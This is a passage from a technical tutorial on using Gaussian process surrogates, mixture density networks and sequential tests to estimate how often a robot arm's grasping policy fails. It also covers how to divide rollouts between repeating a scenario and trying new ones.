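The formula needs at least two rollouts of every scenario, and Ankenman and colleagues recommend ten or more. A tester who has run some scenarios only once must leave those results out or use another method.

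Ten repeats may be enough to estimate the mean, but they are few for estimating a failure probability. If the margins follow a bell curve, the standard deviation estimated from ten rollouts has a standard error of about 24 per cent. If the tester knows the mean exactly but misjudges the noise by one standard error in either direction, the estimated failure probability ranges from 9 to 21 per cent for B, and from 0.05 to 2.2 per cent for A, a factor of about 40. With 100 rollouts, A's range narrows to between 0.4 and 1.0 per cent. *Gearing Gaussian process modeling and sequential design towards noisy simulators* (Binois, Fadikar and Stevens, 2024) likewise found that variance estimates for a simulated epidemic were still imprecise with 100 repeats. Pooling estimates from neighbouring scenarios helps, provided the noise changes gradually.

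### A second Gaussian process for the noise

The method of Binois, Gramacy and Ludkovski, which they released as a software package called *hetGP*, doesn't require repeats. It uses one Gaussian process for the mean margin and another for the logarithm of the noise variance:

$$\sigma^2(x) = e^{g(x)}, \qquad g \sim \text{Gaussian process}$$

Here g(x) is the log noise variance, not the hidden score in the model for verdicts. Taking the exponential keeps the variance positive and makes the model interpolate by ratio. Halfway between a position with noise of 0.2 cm and one with noise of 1.0 cm, it would predict roughly 0.45 cm instead of the average, 0.6 cm.

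The model can estimate the noise from one rollout per position because it assumes that the mean margin changes smoothly. Suppose the tester runs one rollout at each of four positions within a centimetre of each other, and the margins are 3, −1, 2.5 and 0.5 cm. If the mean margin can't change that fast, most of the variation must be noise.

The software starts by fitting a constant-noise model. At each scenario, it calculates the average squared difference between that model's prediction and the results, and uses its logarithm as a first guess at the noise. It then adjusts the mean and the noise together to make the recorded margins as probable as possible, while keeping the noise smooth. If the best constant-noise model fits better than the result, the software returns that model instead. According to Binois and colleagues, this usually happens because there are too few data to justify a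 varying noise level.

One test of hetGP used a standard set of 133 acceleration measurements from simulated motorcycle crashes, taken at 94 different times. No time had more than six measurements and many had only one, so stochastic kriging could not have used these data.

Running each scenario several times still helps. In the epidemic example, Binois, Fadikar and Stevens fitted hetGP to two designs of 2,500 simulations each, one with 25 scenarios run 100 times and the other with 2,500 scenarios run once. The predictions differed only slightly, but the design with repeats estimated the noise better at one end of the range and took 0.09 seconds to fit instead of 396.

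Repeats at the same position are also the only way to tell a steep fall in the mean margin from large noise. The hetGP package has an option that forces the noise to change more slowly across scenarios than the mean does. This is a reasonable safeguard for many simulators, but it could be wrong at a grasp limit, where the noise may rise and fall within a few millimetres. A tester who suspects such a limit should leave the option off and repeat some rollouts near it. *Replication or exploration?* (Binois, Huang and colleagues, 2019) shows that, with enough noise, a repeat can improve the surrogate more than a new scenario would.

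Another weakness of hetGP is that it treats its single best estimate of the noise as correct. Patil, Gramacy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Vecchia approximated Bayesian heteroskedastic Gaussian processes* that this understates the uncertainty. Their version averages over many plausible noise surfaces, and they applied it to more than nine million simulations of lake temperature. For a failure probability, an error in the noise matters as much as an error in the mean. In spatial statistics, by contrast, the noise is often only measurement error, and *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020) notes that few people there want to predict it.

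### A robot that catches its balance

Kuindersma, Grupen and Barto used a related model on a real robot. Theirs also has a second Gaussian process for the log noise variance, but it keeps track of how uncertain that estimate is. The exact calculation has no closed formula, so they use a *variational* approximation, which replaces the true distribution of the log noise with the bell curve that fits it best. If that curve has mean ḡ(x) and variance v²(x), the variance of the next outcome is

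$$s_n^2(x) + e^{\,\bar g(x) + v^2(x)/2}$$

The last term grows with v², so being unsure about the noise widens the prediction.

Their robot, the uBot-5, weighs 19 kg, stands about 60 cm tall and balances on two wheels. A 3.3 kg weight swung from the ceiling and hit it in the upper body. With its arms held still, the robot consistently failed to recover. The search therefore varied three numbers that set how quickly the power to the arm joints faded, to find arm movements that would keep the robot upright. Here x was a controller setting instead of a scenario, and the outcome was the energy used plus a penalty of 5 if the robot failed to stabilise, so lower was better.

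Kuindersma and colleagues ran 45 trials, amounting to about two and a half minutes of movement. They chose the first 15 at random, the next 15 for their expected reduction in cost, and the last 15 with a randomly varying attitude to risk. They then selected four settings by minimising

$$\text{mean cost} + \kappa \times \text{standard deviation}$$

with κ at 2, 0, −1.5 and −2. A positive κ favours consistent settings and a negative one favours erratic ones. They ran each selected setting ten more times. The most erratic one, with κ at −2, failed about half the time, and its costs varied significantly more than those of the other settings. The setting chosen with κ at −1.5 also varied more, but the difference was not statistically significant. The settings with κ at 2 and 0 behaved almost identically.

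The model needed only 45 trials to find a setting with erratic outcomes, without deliberately repeating any. A failure search could look for erratic scenarios in the same way. However, ten runs give only a rough estimate of the failure rate, since five failures in ten are compatible with any failure probability from about 19 to 81 per cent. Kuindersma and colleagues also warn that the model tends to need more initial trials than one with constant noise.

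### From a mean and a noise level to p(x)

With a mean and a noise level for each scenario, the earlier formula for bell-curve margins, p(x) = Φ(−μ(x)/σ(x)), gives a map of the failure probability. Only the outcome noise belongs in σ(x). If the tester also includes the model's uncertainty about the mean, the result is the predicted chance that the next rollout fails, averaged over the means that are still plausible. Averaging over the noise as well gives

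$$\Pr(\text{next rollout fails}) = \int \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\mu_n(x)}{\sqrt{s_n^2(x) + e^{g}}}\right)\mathcal{N}\big(g;\, \bar g(x), v^2(x)\big)\, dg$$

The integral has no exact solution, but a weighted sum can approximate it closely. Kuindersma and colleagues evaluate a similar integral for their acquisition rule at 45 values of g.

To see how uncertain p(x) is, which this average does not show, the tester can draw a mean and a log noise variance from their bell curves, calculate Φ(−μ/σ), and repeat this several thousand times. Suppose ten rollouts of B happen to give the correct mean of 1.0 cm, with an uncertainty of 0.3 cm, and the correct noise of 1.0 cm, with an uncertainty of 24 per cent. The predicted chance that the next rollout fails is then 17 per cent, close to the true 15.9 per cent, but the middle 95 per cent of the draws run from about 3 to 36 per cent. If the tester had recorded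 only verdicts and seen two failures in ten, the 95 per cent interval would have been wider, from 3 to 56 per cent.

### Two kinds of outcome

This analysis assumes that the margins in each scenario follow a normal distribution. Suppose the arm either grips the cube properly or catches it by a corner, so that the margin is 3 cm on 80 per cent of runs and −1 cm on the other 20 per cent. The mean is 2.2 cm and the standard deviation is 1.6 cm, so the formula gives a failure probability of Φ(−1.375), or 8.5 per cent, when the true probability is 20 per cent.

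| Margins | Mean (cm) | Standard deviation (cm) | Formula | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 on 80% of runs, −1 on 20% | 2.2 | 1.6 | 8.5% | 20% |
| +3 on 80% of runs, −3 on 20% | 1.8 | 2.4 | 22.7% | 20% |
| +5 on half of runs, +1 on half | 3.0 | 2.0 | 6.7% | 0% |

In the second row the failures are worse but no more frequent, yet the estimate more than doubles. In the third row the arm never fails.

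More rollouts don't correct the error, because they bring the estimates closer to a mean of 2.2 and a standard deviation of 1.6. The reported uncertainty therefore narrows around the incorrect figure of 8.5 per cent. Stochastic kriging, hetGP and the variational model all have this weakness. *Prediction Intervals for Simulation Metamodeling* (2022) notes that standard stochastic kriging does not directly estimate the shape of the outcome noise. Kuindersma and colleagues list cost distributions with several peaks as a problem for future work, especially where unobservable initial differences lead to qualitatively different outcomes.

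Kuindersma, Grupen and Barto's own experiments include a case of this. In *Variational Bayesian Optimization for Runtime Risk-Sensitive Control*, the conference version of the work, they simulate a motor that swings a pendulum upright and whose maximum strength changes at random from run to run. A cautious setting always takes three swings, and its cost in the examples they show ranges from 15.9 to 18.2. A bold setting attempts it in two swings, which works only when the motor is strong. Its cost is 13.0 with a strong motor and 19.9 with a weak one.

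A tester can detect the problem by comparing the formula's predictions with the verdicts. In 100 rollouts of the 80–20 scenario, the formula predicts eight or nine failures, but the tester will see about 20, a gap of about four standard deviations. When no scenario has that many rollouts, the tester can add up the predicted failures over a region and compare the total with the number of failures observed there.

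### Mixture density networks

One remedy is to let the surrogate predict several kinds of outcome. Christopher Bishop proposed the *mixture density network* for this purpose in 1994, and roboticists have since taken it up. It is a neural network that takes a scenario x and outputs a weight πⱼ, a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ for each of J bell curves. The predicted distribution of the margin y is their weighted sum:

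$$q(y \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \pi_j(x)\, \mathcal{N}\big(y;\, \mu_j(x), \sigma_j^2(x)\big)$$

The weights are positive and add up to one. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded margins as probable as possible. The failure probability is then the weighted sum of the failure probabilities of the separate curves:

$$p(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \pi_j(x)\, \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu_j(x)}{\sigma_j(x)}\right)$$

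For the 80–20 scenario, a well-trained network would put one narrow curve around 3 cm with a weight of 0.8 and another around −1 cm with a weight of 0.2. The formula then gives 20 per cent.

The network can pool results from similar scenarios, so it doesn't need repeated rollouts of any one scenario, but it needs enough rollouts nearby to show each kind of outcome. Ten rollouts have about a one in nine chance of missing an outcome that occurs 20 per cent of the time, and about a six in ten chance of missing one that occurs 5 per cent of the time. A network also has many more parameters than a Gaussian process, so it usually needs far more data.

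During training, one of the network's curves can collapse onto a single rollout, because a curve with almost no width gives that result an extremely high likelihood. Testers usually prevent this by setting a minimum width. The network estimates outcome noise but not model uncertainty, so it may predict a precise mixture for a corner of the table where nobody has run a rollout. Comparing the predictions of several networks trained from different starting points gives a rough indication of where model uncertainty is high.

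| Method | Repeats needed per scenario | Assumed shape of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic kriging | At least 2, preferably 10 or more | Bell curve |
| hetGP | None, but repeats improve the noise estimate | Bell curve |
| Variational model | None | Bell curve of uncertain width |
| Mixture density network | None, but many rollouts overall | Several bell curves |

A tester can also model a quantile of the margin directly, which avoids assuming a shape for the noise. The 2024 review by Binois and colleagues describes two ways to do this. One fits a Gaussian process to quantiles from repeated runs. The other estimates the quantiles from single runs, with more approximation. In the epidemic example, the two gave similar results when there were repeats. Estimating the 5 per cent quantile from repeats takes many rollouts, though, because only one in 20 falls below it.

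### A comparison on noisy thresholds

A tester who suspects that the noise doesn't follow a bell curve might, to be safe, keep only the signs of the margins and use a binary surrogate. Lyu, Binois and Ludkovski (2020) tested this choice in *Evaluating Gaussian Process Metamodels and Sequential Designs for Noisy Level Set Estimation*, where the task was to find where the mean of a noisy function is above zero. They used known functions with one, two and six inputs, budgets of 100, 150 and 1,000 runs, and four kinds of noise, none a simple bell curve.

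The main surrogates were a Gaussian process with constant noise, a Gaussian process with *Student-t* noise, a Student-t process, and a Gaussian process fitted only to the signs. The Student-t distribution resembles a bell curve but allows more extreme values, so a single extreme result shifts the fitted surface less. In a Student-t process, the surface itself follows such a distribution. The table gives the average percentage of the input space that each surrogate put on the wrong side of zero, with the acquisition rule that worked best for it.

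| Noise | Inputs | Plain | Student-t noise | Student-t process | Signs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, constant | 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| | 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| | 6 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 8.0 |
| Large, varying with x | 1 | 15.7 | 12.5 | 16.4 | 8.8 |
| | 2 | 10.4 | 9.0 | 12.8 | 13.2 |
| | 6 | 11.7 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 11.1 |

Of the 12 combinations, the surrogate with Student-t noise had the lowest error in eight and the plain surrogate in one. Using only the signs gave a lower error than the plain surrogate in four combinations and a lower error than the Student-t surrogate in two. Lyu and colleagues explain that discarding the sizes removes the influence of outliers but also loses information, so it helps only when the noise is strong or the model badly misrepresents the noise. With six inputs, the lost information usually mattered more than the protection from outliers.

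These results favour margins, but they don't carry over directly to failure search. Lyu and colleagues look for where the mean margin crosses zero, which is where the failure probability is 50 per cent if the noise is symmetric. A tester looking for scenarios with a failure probability above 10 per cent needs to know the lower tail of the margins as well as the mean. Student-t noise helps to estimate the mean because it gives outliers less weight, but in a robot test the outliers may be the runs in which the robot drops the cube. The comparison leaves out hetGP, so it doesn't show whether modelling the changing noise would have worked better than tolerating extreme values.

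Lyu and colleagues also applied the surrogates to deciding when to exercise a financial option early, repeating each scenario and fitting the surrogates to the averages. With 15 or more repeats, the plain Gaussian process did about as well as the more elaborate alternatives, because averages of many runs vary less and are closer to a bell curve. Averaging works well for estimating a mean, but it hides failures. In the 80–20 scenario, the average of 15 rollouts has a standard deviation of only 0.4 cm around 2.2 cm, so it is almost never negative, even though one rollout in five drops the cube.

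### When margins beat verdicts

Margins have an advantage in scenarios like A and B, but it disappears quickly if the margins don't follow a bell curve. In the 80–20 scenario, the formula's estimate of the failure rate is about 11.5 percentage points too low, however many rollouts the tester runs. The failure rate counted from verdicts has a standard error of 40/√n points after n rollouts, which falls below 11.5 after about a dozen. From then on, counting failures is typically more accurate than using the margins.

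The size of the margin must also be meaningful on both sides of zero. The lifting margin doesn't meet this requirement, because every clean miss gets the same score, −2 cm. Changing that score to −10 cm would change the mean, the standard deviation and the estimated failure probability, even though the arm would fail just as often.

A sensible approach is to record both the margin and the verdict of each rollout and fit a surrogate to each. The margins can guide the search while few failures have been found. If the two surrogates disagree by more than their uncertainties can explain, it is safer to estimate p(x) from the verdicts. A histogram of the margins from repeated rollouts will often show why the surrogates disagree.

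The choice is hardest when failures are rare. Fifty rollouts of scenario A will probably contain no failures, so we can't use verdicts alone to distinguish a failure probability of 0.6 per cent from one of 0.01 per cent. We can use the margins, but only if we assume that the bell curve continues below the lowest margin observed. If the arm also misses the cube completely once in 100 runs, for an unrelated reason, there is about a 60 per cent chance that this won't happen in any of the fifty rollouts. The estimate would then be 0.6 per cent when the true figure is about 1.6 per cent.

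## Repeating a scenario or trying a new one

The surrogates in the previous section can use data from both repeated and new scenarios, so a tester has to decide how to divide a limited number of rollouts between them. The best division depends first on the goal of the search.

### Finding failures quickly

Suppose 2 per cent of scenarios fail half the time and the rest never fail. A tester with 400 rollouts picks scenarios at random and runs each one r times. The expected number of bad scenarios that fail at least once is

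$$\frac{400}{r} \times 0.02 \times \left(1 - 0.5^{\,r}\right)$$

| Runs per scenario | Scenarios tried | Bad scenarios among them | Bad scenarios exposed | Chance of exposing none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 8 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 200 | 4 | 3 | 4.9% |
| 4 | 100 | 2 | 1.9 | 15% |

The first run of a new scenario has a 1 per cent chance of showing that the scenario is bad. If it passes, the scenario is only about half as likely to be bad as an untested one, so a second run has about a 0.5 per cent chance of showing that it is bad. If the first run fails, a second can help confirm the failure but can't expose anything new.

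Trying new scenarios has less of an advantage over repeating old ones when bad scenarios rarely fail. If they failed only 5 per cent of the time, running each scenario once would expose an average of 0.40 bad scenarios, and running each four times would expose 0.37.

The advantage of running each scenario only once can also disappear when changing scenarios takes time. Suppose the tester has 2,000 minutes, a rollout takes one minute, and each new scenario takes four minutes to set up. Running each scenario once covers 400 scenarios and exposes four bad ones, while running each twice covers only 333 but exposes five.

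### The best number of repeats for an average

To estimate the overall risk, a tester can draw n scenarios from the distribution in use, run each one r times and average the verdicts. The estimate has two sources of error. The failure probability differs between scenarios, with variance B, and the verdict varies between runs of one scenario, with an average variance W. The variance of the estimate is

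$$\frac{1}{n}\left(B + \frac{W}{r}\right)$$

Repeating a scenario reduces only the second term, while trying a new one reduces both. If running rollouts were the only work involved, one run per scenario would always be best.

Now suppose that each new scenario costs c_s to set up and each rollout costs c_r. A total budget C pays for n = C/(c_s + r c_r) scenarios, and the variance becomes

$$\frac{1}{C}\left(B c_s + W c_r + r\,B c_r + \frac{W c_s}{r}\right)$$

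Only the last two terms depend on r. One rises with r and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

$$r^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{c_s\, W}{c_r\, B}}$$

Survey statisticians use the same formula to decide how many households to interview in each village they visit.

For the arm with the bad corner, B is 0.0023 and W is 0.0219, so W is 9.6 times as large. The costs below are invented.

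| Test | Extra cost of a new scenario | Cost of a rollout | Formula | Runs per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap simulator | 0.1 seconds | 10 seconds | 0.3 | 1 |
| Robot, slow to change scenario | 15 minutes | 1 minute | 12 | 12 |
| Robot, slow reset before every run | None | 16 minutes | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, a tester has to swap objects, move lights and check positions for each new scenario, but can quickly put the cube back between repeats. In a 40-hour week, the tester could run 89 scenarios 12 times each, for a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, or 150 scenarios once each, for a standard error of 1.3 points.

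A slow reset is a reason to repeat a scenario only if the repeat doesn't need the reset. In the third row, the tester has to rebuild the scene before every run, so a repeat takes as long as a new scenario. The same was true of Cowling's test with the coloured balls, where the operator had 20 seconds to return the balls whether the next placement was a repeat or a new one.

Testers seldom know B and W in advance. Two rollouts in each of several dozen scenarios would give rough estimates, but one rollout in each would not, because a single failure could come from a scenario that always fails or one that seldom does. The estimates needn't be accurate, because using 6 or 24 repeats instead of 12 increases the variance by only about 12 per cent. The formula assumes that repeats are independent, so 12 consecutive runs on a warming motor would provide less information than it implies.

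### Looking ahead when mapping the whole space

An average doesn't show where the policy fails. For that the tester needs a map, and a repeat improves the map in one place while a new scenario extends it. *Replication or exploration?*, by Binois and colleagues, gives a rule for choosing between them. It minimises the surrogate's uncertainty about the mean margin, added up over the whole space:

$$I_n = \int s_n^2(x)\, dx$$

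One more run, at a scenario x′, would reduce this total by

$$\Delta(x') = \frac{\int c_n(x, x')^2\, dx}{s_n^2(x') + \sigma^2(x')}$$

where cₙ(x, x′) is the surrogate's current covariance between the mean margins at x and x′. The numerator is large if a run at x′ would be informative about much of the space. The denominator is large if the result would be noisy. The same formula covers repeats, for which x′ is a scenario already run.

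Let Δ_rep be the reduction from the best available repeat. Repeating is the best next step if no new scenario would achieve a larger reduction, which means that every untested x′ satisfies

$$\sigma^2(x') \;\ge\; \frac{\int c_n(x, x')^2\, dx}{\Delta_{\text{rep}}} - s_n^2(x')$$

The tester should repeat a scenario when the untested ones are all so noisy that running any of them once would be no more useful than the repeat.

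This condition can be hard to meet. For example, a table might have only two cube positions, too far apart for a run at one to give information about the other. Before any runs, the mean margin at each position has a standard deviation of 2 cm, or a variance of 4 cm². The tester runs the first position once, with noise of 1 cm, which reduces the variance there to 0.8 cm². A repeat would reduce it by another 0.8²/(0.8 + 1), or 0.36 cm². A first run at the second position would reduce the variance there by 4²/(4 + σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise at that position. This is 3.2 cm² if σ is also 1 cm. The repeat removes more variance only if σ exceeds about 6.4 cm.

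On a real table, the choice between repeating a position and trying a new one is closer, because after enough runs every untested position has tested neighbours. Binois and colleagues illustrate this with five tested points and two possible noise curves that agree at those points but differ between them. The best next step is a repeat under the higher curve and a new point under the lower one. Even if the noise is the same everywhere, repeating can be best, most often at the edges of the space.

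Choosing only the best next step is shortsighted because it ignores that a new scenario can be repeated later. The rule therefore compares plans for the next h + 1 runs, where each plan has one new scenario and h repeats. With h = 3 there are four plans, with the new scenario first, second, third or last. The program calculates the uncertainty remaining at the end of each plan, carries out the first step of the best one, then plans again. In one example, the best plan was three repeats followed by a new scenario, so the next run was a repeat.

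The program can plan this way because a Gaussian process's uncertainty doesn't depend on the results when the kernel and noise are fixed. A surrogate fitted to pass/fail verdicts lacks this property, so a similar rule would have to average over the possible outcomes.

A larger h tends to produce more repeats. Binois and colleagues offer two ways to adjust h during the search. *Target* keeps the ratio of distinct scenarios to total runs near a chosen value. *Adapt* compares the repeats so far with an ideal allocation from Ankenman and colleagues. In that allocation, each scenario's share of the runs is proportional to its noise standard deviation times a measure of its influence on the rest of the map.

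### How the look-ahead rule performed

On a one-input test function with a budget of 500 runs, Adapt and a fixed h of 4 gave the most accurate predictions. Adapt used only 60 distinct inputs and ran some of them up to 30 times.

A second experiment compared complete strategies on 1,000 randomly generated functions, with 200 runs for each. With h set to 0, the rule considered only the next run. Choosing runs one at a time gave the best estimates of the mean when the surrogate modelled how the noise varied. With a constant-noise surrogate, choosing runs one at a time was not significantly better than spacing them evenly. This makes sense, because a surrogate that assumes the same noise everywhere can't direct extra repeats to the noisy places.

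The results for real simulators depended on how large the noise was compared with the differences between inputs. For a simulated epidemic, where the noise was large in places, Binois and colleagues allowed 500 runs. The errors in the predicted mean were almost the same for every h, but settings that favoured repeats predicted the mean and noise together better. They were also faster, taking 257 seconds on average with h = 2, compared with 812 when the method always preferred new inputs.

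In an inventory simulator with a budget of 2,000 runs, trying new inputs worked better than repeating old ones. The noise was smaller relative to the signal, and the best setting almost never repeated an input. Adapt eventually matched its performance, using 1,086 distinct inputs on average. Target, set to average five runs per input, tried far too few different inputs.

These tests support the rule for mapping the mean margin, but a map of p(x) also needs the noise level. In the experiment with random functions, a simple design with random numbers of repeats estimated the noise better than choosing runs one at a time. The rule also weights uncertainty equally in all scenarios. If the arm clears the threshold by 5 cm on average, with noise of 0.5 cm, an error of 0.2 cm in the mean barely changes the failure probability. In scenario B, where the mean and the noise are both 1 cm, the same error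 changes it by about five percentage points. A tester interested in failures should therefore weight the integral towards scenarios where an error would noticeably change p(x).

The 2024 review by Binois and colleagues shows what the rule does in a simpler, one-input version of the epidemic example. About 900 runs, chosen one at a time, covered about 120 distinct scenarios, an average of seven or eight runs each. The repeats were spread fairly evenly, except at one end of the input's range, where the noise was smaller.

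The review then turns to a different goal, finding where the mean crosses a threshold. This time, the search chose a scenario at each step and enough repeats to reduce the variance there by at least 10 per cent. It reached 1,000 runs in about 30 steps, with the repeats concentrated on both sides of the crossing. Choosing runs in batches suits a simulator that can run many copies at once, while choosing them one at a time makes more sense when each run is slow.

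### Larger batches near the threshold

A threshold search returns to the same neighbourhood again and again, because the scenarios that are hardest to classify lie close to the boundary. Running one scenario ten times there gives almost the same information as running ten neighbours once each, and the surrogate is much faster to fit. Lyu and Ludkovski (2020), in *Adaptive Batching for Gaussian Process Surrogates*, therefore let the number of repeats grow as the search closes in. Some of their methods use the formula for the variance that would remain at x after r runs there:

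$$s_{\text{new}}^2(x, r) = s_n^2(x)\, \frac{\sigma^2/r}{\sigma^2/r + s_n^2(x)}$$

They compare five methods, of which the first three use this formula:

- *Multi-level batching* first picks the scenario with a rule like the straddle, then picks the batch size from a list that runs from 5 to 300. It takes the largest batch that would leave the uncertainty at or above a target. When even the smallest batch would go below the target, the target falls.
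- *Ratchet batching* does the same, but the batch size can only stay the same or move up one place on the list.
- *Adaptive batched stepwise uncertainty reduction* (ABSUR) picks the scenario and the batch size together. It maximises the expected reduction in the chance of misclassifying the scenario, divided by the cost of the runs plus the computing time for the next step.
- *Adaptive design with stepwise allocation* (ADSA) can go back to old scenarios. At each step it either gives a whole batch to a new scenario or divides it among those already run, depending on which would do more to reduce the uncertainty near the boundary.
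- *Deterministic design with stepwise allocation* (DDSA) simply alternates between those two options.

With multi-level batching, if the noise is 3 cm and the target uncertainty is 0.6 cm, an unvisited corner with an uncertainty of 2 cm gets 20 runs, and a position already known to within 0.8 cm gets 10. If the target later fell to 0.3 cm, each would get 80 runs.

Lyu and Ludkovski tested the methods on known functions, using 2,000 runs for those with two inputs and 6,000 for those with six. The baseline used a fixed batch of ten runs. They measured error as the percentage of the input space on the wrong side of the estimated boundary.

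| Method | Distinct inputs (2-D) | Seconds (2-D) | Error (2-D) | Distinct inputs (6-D) | Seconds (6-D) | Error (6-D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed batch of 10 | 200 | 119 | 1.9% | 600 | 1,935 | 3.0% |
| Multi-level | 38 | 9 | 1.8% | 241 | 294 | 3.7% |
| Ratchet | 39 | 8 | 2.1% | 143 | 105 | 5.8% |
| ABSUR | 35 | 10 | 2.1% | 160 | 290 | 7.0% |
| ADSA | 34 | 14 | 2.0% | 172 | 199 | 4.3% |
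| DDSA | 37 | 8 | 2.2% | 142 | 102 | 5.0% |

Every method used the same number of simulator runs, so the savings are in computing time. With two inputs, these savings barely reduced accuracy. With six inputs, every adaptive method made more errors than the fixed batch, and ABSUR made more than twice as many.

With 30,000 runs and six inputs, the best adaptive method, ADSA, had an error of 1.6 per cent and took 996 seconds. A fixed batch of 100 had the same error and took 462 seconds, but a fixed batch of 200 had an error of 2.9 per cent. Lyu and Ludkovski acknowledge that a well-chosen fixed batch can do very well, but they argue for adaptive batches because nobody knows the right size in advance and it changes with the budget.

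They also ran a look-ahead rule that places one run at a time, on a two-input function whose noise varied across the input space. Its error was 3.2 per cent, similar to the adaptive methods' 3.0 to 3.5 per cent, but it took about two and a half hours, compared with 1.3 to 5.4 seconds for the adaptive methods.

In robot testing, how much these savings matter depends on how long a rollout takes. On a fast simulator that produces thousands of rollouts a minute, fitting the surrogate could easily take longer than the runs, so large batches make sense. On a real arm where 2,000 rollouts take a week, saving 110 seconds of computing makes no practical difference, so small batches are better unless changing the scenario is slow. ABSUR accounts for this by including the time a run takes, and Lyu and Ludkovski note that longer runs lead to more exploration.

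### Repeats in risk-averse optimisation

Some methods repeat each setting because the noise is part of what they optimise. Makarova, Usmanova and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-averse Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization*, propose a method called RAHBO for finding settings that perform well and consistently. It maximises

$$f(x) - \alpha\, \sigma^2(x)$$

where f(x) is the average performance, σ²(x) is the noise variance, and α sets how strongly the user wants to avoid noise. RAHBO runs every chosen setting a fixed number of times, k. It fits one Gaussian process to the averages of the repeats and another to their sample variances. The next setting is the one with the best plausible score, which combines a high estimate of the mean with a low estimate of the noise.

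It is hard to choose k, the number of runs per setting. A large k gives better noise estimates but wastes more runs on hopeless settings, because every setting gets the same number. The theoretical guarantee from Makarova and colleagues reflects this trade-off but doesn't give a simple formula for the best k.

One test of RAHBO used a function with three equally high peaks and different noise at each, with k = 10. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation spent most of its runs on the noisiest peak, probably because its uncertainty shrank most slowly there, while RAHBO favoured the least noisy one. When tuning a simulated Swiss X-ray free-electron laser, RAHBO similarly chose settings with much less noise and only slightly lower average performance.

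Che, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization for Risk-Aware AutoRL*, replace the fixed k with an adaptive number of repeats between 2 and 20. Their method, ERAHBO, tunes the settings of reinforcement learning programs, so each run trains an agent from the beginning. After each repeat, it compares the highest plausible score of the current setting with the lowest plausible score of the best setting so far. It stops repeating once the first is no higher than the second, because the current setting is then very unlikely to be the best.

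The number of runs needed to rule out one of two settings grows with the inverse square of the gap between them. If the gap is half as large, it takes about four times as many runs, so most repeats go to close contenders.

Che and colleagues tested ERAHBO on 19 combinations of learning algorithm and task. For each combination, they had already trained agents 50 times with each of 512 settings, so they could look up results during the search instead of training again. They ranked four methods from best (1) to worst (4) on each combination.

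| Method | Average final rank | Runs to cut the initial shortfall to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| ERAHBO, 2 to 20 repeats | 1.79 | 194 |
| RAHBO, 2 repeats | 2.37 | 148 |
| RAHBO, 20 repeats | 2.42 | 305 |
| Ordinary optimisation, 20 repeats | 3.42 | 359 |

The last column covers only the 11 combinations on which all four methods got that far. ERAHBO ranked significantly better than the two methods with 20 repeats, but not significantly better than RAHBO with two repeats. The two-repeat version improved fastest but was unreliable, tending to finish either first or last. ERAHBO beat both versions of RAHBO in 7 of the 19 combinations and at least one of them in 16.

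The method did worst on a group of grid-world tasks where few settings worked at all. Without a good setting to compare against, it couldn't rule out bad ones quickly and kept repeating them. A failure search could have the same problem before it finds a scenario that fails often.

### Reversing the goal

RAHBO and ERAHBO both look for a high average and low noise. The goal of a failure search is to find scenarios with low margins, or with enough noise that some runs fall below zero even though the average is well above it. Reversing the sign of the objective and maximizing ασ²(x) − f(x) can rank scenarios in the wrong order.

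This example uses scenarios A and B again, plus a scenario E with a mean margin of 5 cm and noise of 2.5 cm. The margins follow bell curves, and α is 1.

| Scenario | Failure probability | Reversed score, in centimetres | Reversed score, in metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6% | −0.46 | −0.005 |
| B | 15.9% | 0 | −0.010 |
| E | 2.3% | 1.25 | −0.049 |

In centimetres, E looks the most dangerous and A the least. Switching to metres reverses the order, and neither order puts B first. The variance is in squared units, so changing the units changes its weight relative to the mean. Che and colleagues acknowledge that their objective depends on scale and doesn't directly target failure probabilities. They also removed settings whose training returned no valid number, including 182 of the 512 in one combination. Removing them is reasonable when tuning, but a failure search would need to keep them.

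It is better to keep the two Gaussian processes but change the score to the failure probability, p(x) = Φ(−μ/σ), which doesn't depend on the margin's units. The search would pick the scenario with the highest plausible p(x). When the mean margin is clearly positive, a low estimate of the mean and a high estimate of the noise give that highest value, so RAHBO's preference for low noise also has to be reversed.

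ERAHBO's stopping rule then carries over easily. Suppose the worst scenario so far fails at least 12 per cent of the time, even on a favourable reading, and a few repeats show that a new scenario has a mean margin of at least 2.6 cm and noise of at most 1.6 cm. The new scenario therefore fails at most about 5 per cent of the time, and the tester can stop repeating it. This rule would suit a search for the worst scenario, but none of these studies tested it on robot failures. It also assumes that margins follow a bell curve, so a tester using it could dismiss a scenario in which the arm usually lifts the cube cleanly but sometimes misses it.

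### Stopping once a scenario is clearly safe or unsafe

A tester who wants to find every scenario whose failure rate is above a threshold does not need to compare scenarios with each other. The tester can decide when to stop repeating a scenario from that scenario's results alone. A classic rule for this is the *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald developed for wartime quality control.

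With a threshold of 10 per cent, the tester might treat 5 per cent as clearly safe and 20 per cent as clearly unsafe, and accept either answer in between. After f failures and s passes, the *likelihood ratio* compares how well the two rates explain the results:

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{0.20}{0.05}\right)^{f} \left(\frac{0.80}{0.95}\right)^{s}$$

Each failure multiplies the ratio by 4, and each pass multiplies it by about 0.84. The tester stops when the ratio reaches 19 and calls the scenario unsafe, or when it falls to 1/19 and calls the scenario safe. These limits keep the chance of a wrong answer at about 5 per cent for a scenario that fails 5 or 20 per cent of the time. Three failures or 18 passes in a row at the start are enough to stop.

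| True failure probability | Average rollouts before stopping |
|---|---|
| 0% | 18 |
| 2% | About 22 |
| 10% | About 45 |
| 50% | About 6 |

A test with a fixed number of rollouts would need about 50 per scenario to achieve the same error rates. The sequential test saves the most rollouts on scenarios that fail often. When a scenario's failure rate is near the threshold, the test saves few rollouts on average and can occasionally run far past 50, so it makes sense to set a maximum and report the scenario as undecided if the test reaches that maximum.

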